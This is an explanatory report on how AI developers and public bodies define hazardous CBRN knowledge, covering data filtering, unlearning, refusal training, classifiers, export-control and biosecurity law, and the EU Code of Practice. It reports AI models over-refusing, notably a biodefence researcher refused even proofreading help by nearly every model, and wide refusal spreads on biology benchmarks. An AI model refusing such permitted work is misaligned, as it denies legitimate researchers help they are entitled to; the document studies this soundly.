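# Public bodies and the definition of hazardous knowledge in AI models

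## What a hazard taxonomy is and how it reaches an AI model

Companies that develop large AI models keep some knowledge out of them, or stop them from giving it out, because it could help someone build a weapon. The main concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Much of this knowledge is dual-use. For example, the virology used to develop vaccines could, in principle, also help an attacker. To restrict such knowledge, a developer needs a hazard taxonomy, which defines which knowledge or capabilities count as dangerous and how dangerous they are. Developers wrote the early taxonomies largely by themselves. Governments now supply parts of these taxonomies through a European code of practice, tests and guidance from AI institutes in Britain and the United States, and a nuclear classifier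 that Anthropic built with the US nuclear security agency.

The restrictions also affect people who work against weapons. In 2026, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence wrote a review of AI biosecurity tests and used AI agents to check its facts. He got refusals from nearly every model he tried and went back to rereading the manuscript himself, as Turner (2026) recounts in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. When a model will not explain a piece of biology, or even proofread it, the user cannot tell from the refusal which rule applied or who decided that the knowledge was dangerous.

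AI developers do not agree on what counts as hazardous knowledge. Fifteen specialists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, wrote 542 biology questions, including 398 that they thought a model should refuse to answer for a general user and 144 that it should answer. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put these questions to 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the 398 ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, and every model consistently refused only ten questions. Some of this spread reflects how much effort developers put into safeguards more than what they consider hazardous, and the choice of the 398 questions reflects one organisation's view of what is hazardous. But the models also differed in which questions they refused. Anthropic's more often refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones, and two of xAI's refused a noticeably different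 set from models with similar scores. Marshall and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the lack of "a clear definition of what constitutes 'hazardous' information".

### Kinds of knowledge restriction

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sorts the measures available to developers by whether they prevent a model from acquiring a capability, remove the capability afterwards, or leave it in place and block its use. Developers need a definition of "hazardous" before they can apply any of these measures, and its form depends on the measure.

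Pretraining data filtering removes documents from the text that a model first learns from. Few developers describe their filters, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published one in full in *Deep Ignorance*. They work at the research group EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their program first counts the blocklisted words in each document and passes documents with fewer than two. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which estimates the probability that each document is hazardous. The program discards any document that scores above a set cut-off. Someone therefore has to supply the blocklist, the labelled documents and the cut-off before filtering can begin.

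Engineers apply unlearning to a model that is already trained. In one version, circuit breaking, they adjust the network so that its internal activity is scrambled on a "forget" set of texts but unchanged on a "retain" set. In practice, the contents of the forget set define what counts as hazardous knowledge.

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches it to decline certain requests, commonly by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer. The raters need a written policy, and the developer needs examples of requests the model should decline and requests it should answer.

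Input and output filters are separate classifiers that check users' requests, the model's answers, or both. Like data filters, they need labelled examples and a cut-off, but their examples are conversations. A developer can change such a filter without retraining the model, and sometimes does so quickly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of SecureBio's hazardous questions in May 2026 and 73.5% on 2 July. Marshall and colleagues found that, over the same weeks, the share of refusals made by the interface that programs use to reach the model rose from zero to almost 100%.

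Vetted access lets some users get more from a model than others, so its definition has to specify who qualifies as well as which knowledge is restricted. Some training techniques produce two versions of a model, one with the dual-use capability and one without, and the developer can reserve the first for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an alternative in which the developer keeps the filtered model and connects it to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users. This could work because their filtered models could use the material when it was included in the prompt, even though they had not learned it in training.

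Mistakes in the definition are easier to correct in some of these measures than in others. If an output filter blocks too much, the developer can loosen it, but a data filter that removes too much leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge in their filtered models with 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous-topic text, and mostly failed. This durability is useful against an attacker who retrains the model, but it would also make it hard for a developer to restore knowledge removed by mistake.

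None of these methods is specific to weapons. A filter is limited to weapons only by the definition someone gives it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI alignment tools, notes that keyword filters can easily remove particular facts or historical events, while filters built on language models can remove more abstract concepts and viewpoints.

### Category, threshold and item

Such a definition has three levels. The category names a field of harm, such as biological weapons. The threshold sets how much capability or assistance within that field is too much. The item is the particular topic, document, question or indicator that a restriction applies to.

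Thresholds often refer to uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. For example, Anthropic switched on stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make CBRN weapons. Testing for this requires deciding who counts as having a basic scientific education and how much help is significant. The methods for doing so are still unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only as a draft in November 2026 and is inviting comments until 22 February 2027.

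Outside researchers have gone further than most public documents in classifying individual items. SecureBio's scheme has three sets. "Catastrophe Avoidance" is a very narrow group of topics that developers should exclude from training data and that models should refuse to discuss with general users. "Biomedical DURC" (dual-use research of concern) holds material for verified scientists. "Related Biology" covers questions that a model should always answer, including those about commonly known facts on risky subjects. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five levels for the data that train biological AI models, and assigns each type of pathogen data to a level by its expected contribution to dangerous capabilities.

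An instruction such as "remove text about biological weapons" does not give an engineer the words to count or the score to compare that a filter needs. In the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, these details came from several sources. Another research group had earlier assembled 24,453 biology documents as a forget set for unlearning, and a language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, extracted the blocklist's terms from them. Experts labelled the biology examples for the classifier, and a language model labelled the general text. None of these choices was a rule set by a public authority, although some of the researchers worked for a government institute.

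### The same review under different filters

Two developers may both accept "biological weapons" as a category and still not know whether it covers a published review of how influenza spreads between mammals. The review concerns a pathogen, but it is about disease control, and virologists, vets and public health planners read articles like it.

The threshold helps only a little. A summary of published findings probably gives a novice no significant help towards a weapon, since the novice could find it in a library. A developer who worries about experts, or about what a model could do by combining many such summaries, might disagree. The subject is also close to ones that developers do restrict. O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. The test's section on dual-use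 virology includes a question about H5N1 bird flu in a mammal.

The outcome for an individual item depends on engineering choices. O'Brien and colleagues tried three rules on the specialised text they used late in their models' training. Suppose the review contains two blocked terms, which is likely because "pathogen" is one of them. Suppose also that the classifier gives the review an illustrative score of 0.2.

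| Rule for discarding a document | Share of late-stage documents discarded | The influenza review |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more blocked terms | 9.36% | Discarded |
| Two or more blocked terms and a score above 0.0105 | 4.96% | Discarded |
| Two or more blocked terms and a score above 0.5 | 2.02% | Kept |

All three rules cover the same category and use the same word list. On the much larger body of general text from the first stage of training, the strictest rule discarded 8.42% of documents, about nine times the 0.94% that the most lenient discarded. O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier to reduce false alarms, so much of the difference is presumably text about ordinary biology and medicine.

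Test results did not show which rule was right. A model trained on unfiltered text averaged 39.7% on two versions of the hazardous-knowledge test, while models trained on text filtered by the middle and strictest rules averaged 30.5% and 29.9%. Compared with the middle rule, the strictest discarded many more documents and lowered the hazardous-knowledge score by about half a percentage point, but it also lowered scores on general-knowledge tests by about two points. O'Brien and colleagues leave others to weigh removing hazardous knowledge against keeping general knowledge, though they preferred to remove too much rather than let hazardous text through.

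A data filter must keep or discard a whole document, but a refusal applies to a single question, and one document can prompt many questions. Going by SecureBio's descriptions, a request to explain the review's conclusions would fall under Related Biology, while a request for detailed laboratory methods from the studies it cites would fall in the set for verified scientists.

People outside the companies usually cannot find out which of these things happened. By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how, or how much.

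### The public bodies

The European Commission's AI Office, founded in 2024, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It organised the drafting of the July 2025 Code of Practice, which providers of these models can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code lists CBRN among the risks that providers of the most capable models must assess. The AI Office is the only one of the four bodies described here that belongs to a regulator of AI.

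The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. It tests models with the cooperation of their developers and cannot forbid a release. Its influence comes partly from its research and tools. Some of its staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*, and SecureBio ran its 542 questions on Inspect, testing software that the institute published.

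Its American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented this as a change of purpose and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre became industry's main government contact for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

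The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was still new when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) appeared on 28 October. The name matches an executive order of 29 September that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The work stayed the same this time. The list of tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the centre, under its second name, had already signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk also reported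 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent nuclear proliferation. It is much older than the AI institutes, and it knows the hazard from its own weapons work. In April 2024 it began working with Anthropic to test the company's models for proliferation risks. It later helped Anthropic build a classifier, announced in August 2025, that separates benign from concerning conversations about nuclear subjects.

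The involvement of these bodies can be interpreted in three ways. It may give the restrictions legitimacy, because citizens can hold a public body to account for a definition in ways that they cannot hold a company. It may allow regulatory capture, in which those a public body oversees steer its decisions towards their own interests instead of the public's. Or it may only give a company's judgment an official name, while the model refuses exactly what it refused before. More than one of these could be true at once, since a government can make a real decision about a category and still leave an engineer with a cut-off score to decide how to treat the influenza review.

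## What the law already treats as dangerous material or secret knowledge

States defined chemical, biological and nuclear hazards decades before language models existed, so officials who want to help AI developers have many lists to start from. Most of these lists name substances, organisms and machines, which customs officers can stop and inspectors can count. Those officers and inspectors can do little about what a chemist knows. AI developers have to deal with knowledge, because a language model can explain chemicals and microbes but doesn't contain any.

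### Lists of substances, organisms and equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts monitored chemicals into three schedules. The *Annex on Chemicals* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, sets out the criteria. Schedule 1 is mainly for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that carry a similar risk, and that have "little or no use" for peaceful purposes. Schedule 2 chemicals also pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, although some of them have been used as weapons. The classification therefore depends on a chemical's ordinary uses as well as how deadly it is. Member states must collect declarations from companies that deal in scheduled chemicals and must control trade in them, according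 to a World Trade Organization guide.

The schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention list chemicals for inspection, and the annex containing them states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as one unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers newly invented poisons, which an AI filter that copied only the schedules would miss.

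Adding a chemical to the schedules takes much longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018, seven months after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. According to a treaty document published by the Government of Canada, the OPCW's director-general sent the text to every member state, evaluated it, and circulated the evaluation that December. Member states approved changes to Schedule 1 on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). These were the first changes to the annex in the treaty's 22 years, as the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) also notes.

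The main American list for biology is the select agent list, which the departments of health and agriculture keep. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use and transfer the listed organisms and toxins, which include the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox, and the toxin ricin (Federal Select Agent Program fact sheet, 2025). By statute, the departments must review and republish the list every two years (agriculture department rule, Federal Register, 2024).

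The most recent revision shows how open this process can be. The departments published proposals in 2020 and 2024, consulted advisory boards and took public comments, so a microbiologist who disagreed could object before the changes became binding. In December 2024 they removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella* bacteria. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* also describes two proposals that the health department dropped after the comment period. One would have taken the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of the programme's most tightly controlled tier. However, the rules control only physical samples of the bacteria, so a textbook chapter about them needs no registration.

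The Australia Group's lists come closer to covering knowledge. The group began in 1985 as an informal arrangement among governments to coordinate export controls. At its June plenary, it had 42 countries and the European Union as participants (Australia Group, 2026). It has no treaty and no power over exporters. Its experts agree on changes by consensus, and each government then applies them through its own law, according to the WTO. For example, a US Commerce Department rule of December 2024 controlled certain automated peptide-making instruments after the group had agreed to do so, according to *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Many countries outside the group also use the lists. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) calls them "de facto international standards", though the group faces renewed criticism.

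Under the Australia Group's published criteria, its experts consider whether anyone has used or sought an item for weapons, whether it has significant potential for such use, whether controlling it would hinder proliferation, and whether governments could enforce the control at a reasonable cost. Published science would probably fail the last two tests, because a licence requirement cannot remove papers from the libraries that already hold them.

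Most entries on the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) are machines with measurable features, such as the volume of a tank. But the list also covers "technology", meaning the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. This includes spoken instruction, so an engineer who trains a foreign buyer over the telephone may need a licence. The list exempts basic scientific research, the minimum information needed for a patent application, and anything in the public domain, which it defines as available without restrictions on passing it on. The influenza review that some filters keep and others discard would be exempt as soon as a journal published it.

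The position is less clear before publication, as a dispute over an influenza paper showed. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent an American journal his manuscript on how H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between ferrets. Fouchier, who considered the work basic research, applied under protest and got the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that judgment in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied. At the June 2026 plenary, participants discussed AI and the control of "intangible" transfers of technology, but the chair's statement reports only that they noted AI's benefits and risks.

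Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with another kind of list, databases of worrying sequences, and check the customer when they find a match. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the American rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a revised version in 2023, which an executive order then made a condition of federal funding. The revised version (Federal Register, 2023) defines "sequences of concern" as those that may contribute to disease or harm when someone puts them into a new genetic setting. A definition by function like this is much harder to write than a list of organisms.

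The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) published for the White House science office (OSTP), required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened. From October 2026, the companies were also to try to screen for harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. An interagency group was to assess the science first, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In May 2025, before that change took effect, an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework, and ASPR's page on it still lists the replacement as forthcoming. Many of the largest DNA companies screen voluntarily, according to GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, whose signatories want Congress or regulators to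 make screening compulsory. Of all these lists, the DNA lists work most like an AI developer's filter, because a company applies a public category to millions of individual items. But DNA screening controls the delivery of a physical product, while the sequences of many dangerous viruses are in public databases.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Governments also keep lists of nuclear materials and equipment, but American law covers nuclear information as well. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called "restricted data". It includes all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in the category unless the government declassifies it or removes it from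 the category.

Under the ordinary classification rules, information is secret only if an official decides that it is, and the government must own it, have produced it or control it. Restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Read literally, the Atomic Energy Act applies even to a physicist with no government connection who works out a weapon design at home from library books. The Act makes it a crime to pass on restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, and lets the government ask a court to block the disclosure in advance.

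The government used that last power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had written an article outlining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had read public material, interviewed scientists and toured weapons plants, and he wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy obtained a draft, told the editors that parts were restricted data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

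Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the article in March 1979. He accepted that it was no do-it-yourself guide, but he found that it contained important concepts that were not public and that it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He was estimating what is now called uplift, with little evidence beyond the sworn statements of experts who disagreed. He was cautious because he thought a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

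In May a researcher found weapons reports on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos. The government had declassified them by mistake, but Warren kept the order in force. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

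No appeals court has ruled on the "born secret" idea. Warren's order was a preliminary one from a trial court, and it binds no other judge. So it remains unsettled whether Congress can make secret what private people work out from public sources and, if it can, how serious the danger has to be. Language models make the question more pressing because they can combine scattered public facts in seconds, work that took Morland months. On the government's reading of the Act, a developer whose model did this could be communicating restricted data. That gives developers a practical reason to want the department's advice, and it is part of the background to the list of nuclear risk indicators that the NNSA gave Anthropic. The legal doubt matters less than it might, because few companies would want to be the test case.

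### American policy on dual-use biological research

Biology has no equivalent of restricted data. A 1985 presidential directive set the policy that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where national security requires control. But the government usually has no authority to classify a university virologist's findings.

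Criminal law covers explanations of biological and chemical weapons only in narrow cases. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about doing so, if the person sharing the information intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans one. A page that is lawful in a library can therefore be criminal to send to someone known to be planning such a crime. Like the chemical treaty's definition, this law depends on purpose. A program that filters training data has no information about a future user's purpose, and a chatbot has only what the user reveals. British law goes further, because under the Terrorism Act 2000 merely collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence, unless the collector has a reasonable excuse.

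Where no crime is involved, the American government has relied mainly on its position as the largest funder of biology. Its rules on dual-use research come closest to officially defining hazardous biological knowledge. The ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* gives the 2012 definition, which covers research that could reasonably be expected to provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that could be directly misused to pose a significant threat. The policy kept this definition manageable by applying it only to experiments that involved one of 15 named agents and toxins and aimed at one of seven kinds of result.

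The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) widened the range of organisms covered and added a second category for pathogens that research might make capable of causing a pandemic. Its core definition stayed close to the old one. As quoted in Texas Tech University's *Appendix A*, it covers knowledge that people could misapply to do harm with "no, or only minor, modification". The rules were narrower than an earlier proposal that many scientists had feared, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), and the reception was fairly warm. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long asked for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than what came before, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. He complained that the public would learn little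 about the projects the government reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who worried more about impeding useful research, thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had already prepared for it. On 5 May the president signed the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order that gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts called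 that wording vague and overly broad. The 120 days ran out in September 2025 with no new policy. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist on the other side of the argument, who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and was disappointed that nothing had come out.

The replacement appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of organisms. It applies to research with any biological agent, defined broadly enough to include any microbe that can cause disease or other harm in a living organism. Research counts as "dangerous" if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, or bringing back an extinct one, and it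 must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions. If a project might meet both, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences. A good argument for the change is that a list misses new organisms, and an ordinary microbe can become dangerous in the wrong experiment. But researchers can no longer look up whether their work is covered. They must judge whether an experiment might produce one of the outcomes and how bad the consequences could be, then sign a statement of that judgment. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

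The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, presents the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. Many scientists disagree. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM (2026), objected that the categories were broad and that shutting such research down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had found the 2024 rules clearer than the old ones, said the new policy could be read as anything "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought it was intended to chill infectious disease research in general. Both remarks come from a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The suspensions already in force suggest that the worry about breadth has some basis. According to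 the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The policy was still coming into effect in late 2026. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave that deadline as the implementation date. Research institutions had until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions were to continue until the guidance and the review board were in place. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant applicants, describes the agency's implementation work as under way.

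An AI developer would find little to borrow from this policy, because it regulates proposed experiments and most questions to a chatbot concern things people already know. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless an entity on a government list of foreign concerns is involved, and it leaves AI to a group of officials who will monitor developments. It contains little about knowledge itself. Its definition of negative consequences mentions that they "could include an information hazard", but the policy never defines that term. Journals "could consider" stricter review of some manuscripts but are not required to, and the official summary says the policy is not meant to impede publication. Under these rules, an agency might refuse to fund some of the experiments that the influenza review describes, but the rules do not restrict the review itself.

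### When official advice becomes a state restriction

If the state cannot forbid an explanation of published biology, it might get the same result by giving a company a list and letting the company refuse. American courts have dealt with such arrangements since at least 1963, when the Supreme Court decided *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*. Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then call to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped supplying the listed books, and four publishers sued. Justice Brennan wrote, "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats." The Court found that, despite the commission's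 lack of formal power, this was a system of informal censorship with no hearing and no judge.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Court unanimously applied the same principle to a regulator. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's superintendent of financial services, had pressed insurers to drop it because it supported gun rights. She had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in their legal violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not coerce a private company into suppressing it for them. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the official mentioned consequences,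 and whether the company took the message as a threat.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information (Article 11) and the freedom of scientific research (Article 13). Article 52 allows limits on these rights only if the limits are "provided for by law", respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law, but it does not directly bind an AI company that decides on its own what to refuse.

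A restriction can count as the state's even when a company carries it out. Poland challenged a copyright directive that left large platforms little choice but to filter users' uploads automatically. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that this limited users' freedom of expression and that the limit followed from the legislation itself. It upheld the directive, partly because the law barred platforms from blocking lawful uploads. This reasoning is harder to apply to biology. Copyright law determines which uploads are unlawful, but most of the biology that a cautious AI filter blocks is lawful to publish, and no statute identifies the part that is not. The Court did allow legislators to use open wording that can keep pace with technology, so the EU need not put a list of pathogens in a statute. But the more the definition is left to voluntary documents instead of the law, the harder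 it is to argue that the law provides for the restriction.

Those who set a low threshold for when an official list in a company's hands becomes a state restriction can cite *Bantam Books*. The distributor in that case gave in because no single book was worth a fight with the authorities. An AI company has even less at stake in one answer about virology, and it may depend on the same government for contracts and export licences, so a polite request can be enough without a threat. The publishers in Rhode Island could at least find out which titles were on the list. A list of biological or nuclear warning signs may have to stay secret, so a scientist who gets a refusal cannot tell that an official was involved or challenge the entry in court. Those who take this view argue that officials should not be able to privately arrange a ban on an explanation that a legislature could not ban openly.

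The opposing case is that some developers want a list from officials, since they lack the secret knowledge needed to tell an alarming question from a harmless one and would probably block more without it. Officials who share what they know are persuading or informing, which *Vullo* permits. *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) makes the state answerable for a private decision only if it used coercion or gave such significant encouragement that the decision was really its own. A warning about weapons is also not much like the pressure in *Vullo*, which was aimed at a political viewpoint. The company has rights as well. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to display as a form of expression, and a developer could claim the same for what its model declines to write. It is less certain that the model's answers are protected speech. In 2025, at an early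 stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

Users would also have trouble getting a court to hear their claims. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued, saying that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that the officials caused the removals. The platforms had already moderated similar posts under their own rules. AI developers also refused questions about weapons before they had any official list, so a user would have to show that a particular refusal resulted from the government's contribution.

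The opposing case is stronger when a company requested the help and can turn it down. If the company could remove an entry it thought too broad without consequence, the list is advice, however official it looks. If it would risk losing a contract, being investigated or losing access to its market, the list is in effect a rule, and the government should have to defend it as one. But outsiders rarely know which is true, and the company itself may not know until it tries.

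The test also gives different results for different hazards, because the government's power over a company that refuses depends on the field. An Energy Department official who objects to a model's answer on weapon design can invoke a statute that covers the information itself, provides for injunctions and carries prison terms, although its outer limits have been in doubt since 1979. An official who objects to a model's summary of the influenza review has nothing comparable. Governments can attach conditions to research grants, license the export of unpublished know-how and prosecute someone who knowingly helps an attacker, but they have no general power to stop a company from explaining published biology or chemistry, so in those fields they mostly have to rely on persuasion.

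## The hazard category in the EU Code of Practice and what it leaves to companies

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that develop the most capable models to assess and reduce certain large-scale risks, including the risk that a model helps someone carry out a CBRN attack. But the Act does not forbid any particular answer. A company could let its model explain the influenza review to anyone and still comply, if it had studied how the model could help an attacker and had good grounds for judging the risk acceptable. The EU's definition of hazardous knowledge is therefore found in its rules on how companies manage risk.

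### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale. The same term appears in the Act's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, on which the Code rests. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, as Vanschoren (2025) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre. If a much weaker model can recite a fact from a textbook, that fact is therefore hardly a systemic risk in the Act's sense, however unpleasant its subject.

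The definition does not mention weapons, but *Recital 110* of the Act does. Recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties of their own. This one credits "international approaches" with identifying CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered". Similar wording appeared in the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, and in a code of conduct that the G7 governments adopted that October. EU legislators adopted this existing wording without defining it.

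Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that cover, among other things, the "type and nature of the systemic risks". According to Recital 116, these codes should also help to "establish a risk taxonomy". The legislators thus left the taxonomy to a voluntary code that had not yet been written.

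Appendix 1.4 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter lists four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a web copy of the chapter with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the EU AI Act, but the European Commission (2025) states in the Code's opening pages that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

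The chapter applies to few companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow these rules. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, including American and Chinese companies, if they put such models on the EU market, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act (2026).

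The EU's CBRN category may not cover models built only for biology, so a chatbot that discusses proteins could be covered while a specialised tool that designs them is not. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained on proteins and found the Act ambiguous about whether the systemic-risk duties apply to it. They argue that the duties should apply, because such models also have dual-use risks.

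### The wording of the CBRN entry

The first of the two sentences in the Appendix 1.4 entry covers risks from "enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents". "Enabling" is broad, since a model can enable an attack without being its only cause. The entry also sets no minimum number of casualties. "Accidents" extends the category to unintended harm, such as when a well-meaning researcher's experiment goes wrong because of a model's advice.

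The second sentence describes two ways a model could contribute. One is "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which fits a novice who gets further with the model's help. The other is significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, which also covers a trained scientist who could already make a weapon but could make a more harmful one with the model. The entry introduces these routes with a form of the word "including", which under the chapter's glossary marks a minimum, not a complete list. A company therefore has to consider both routes and cannot assume they are the only ones.

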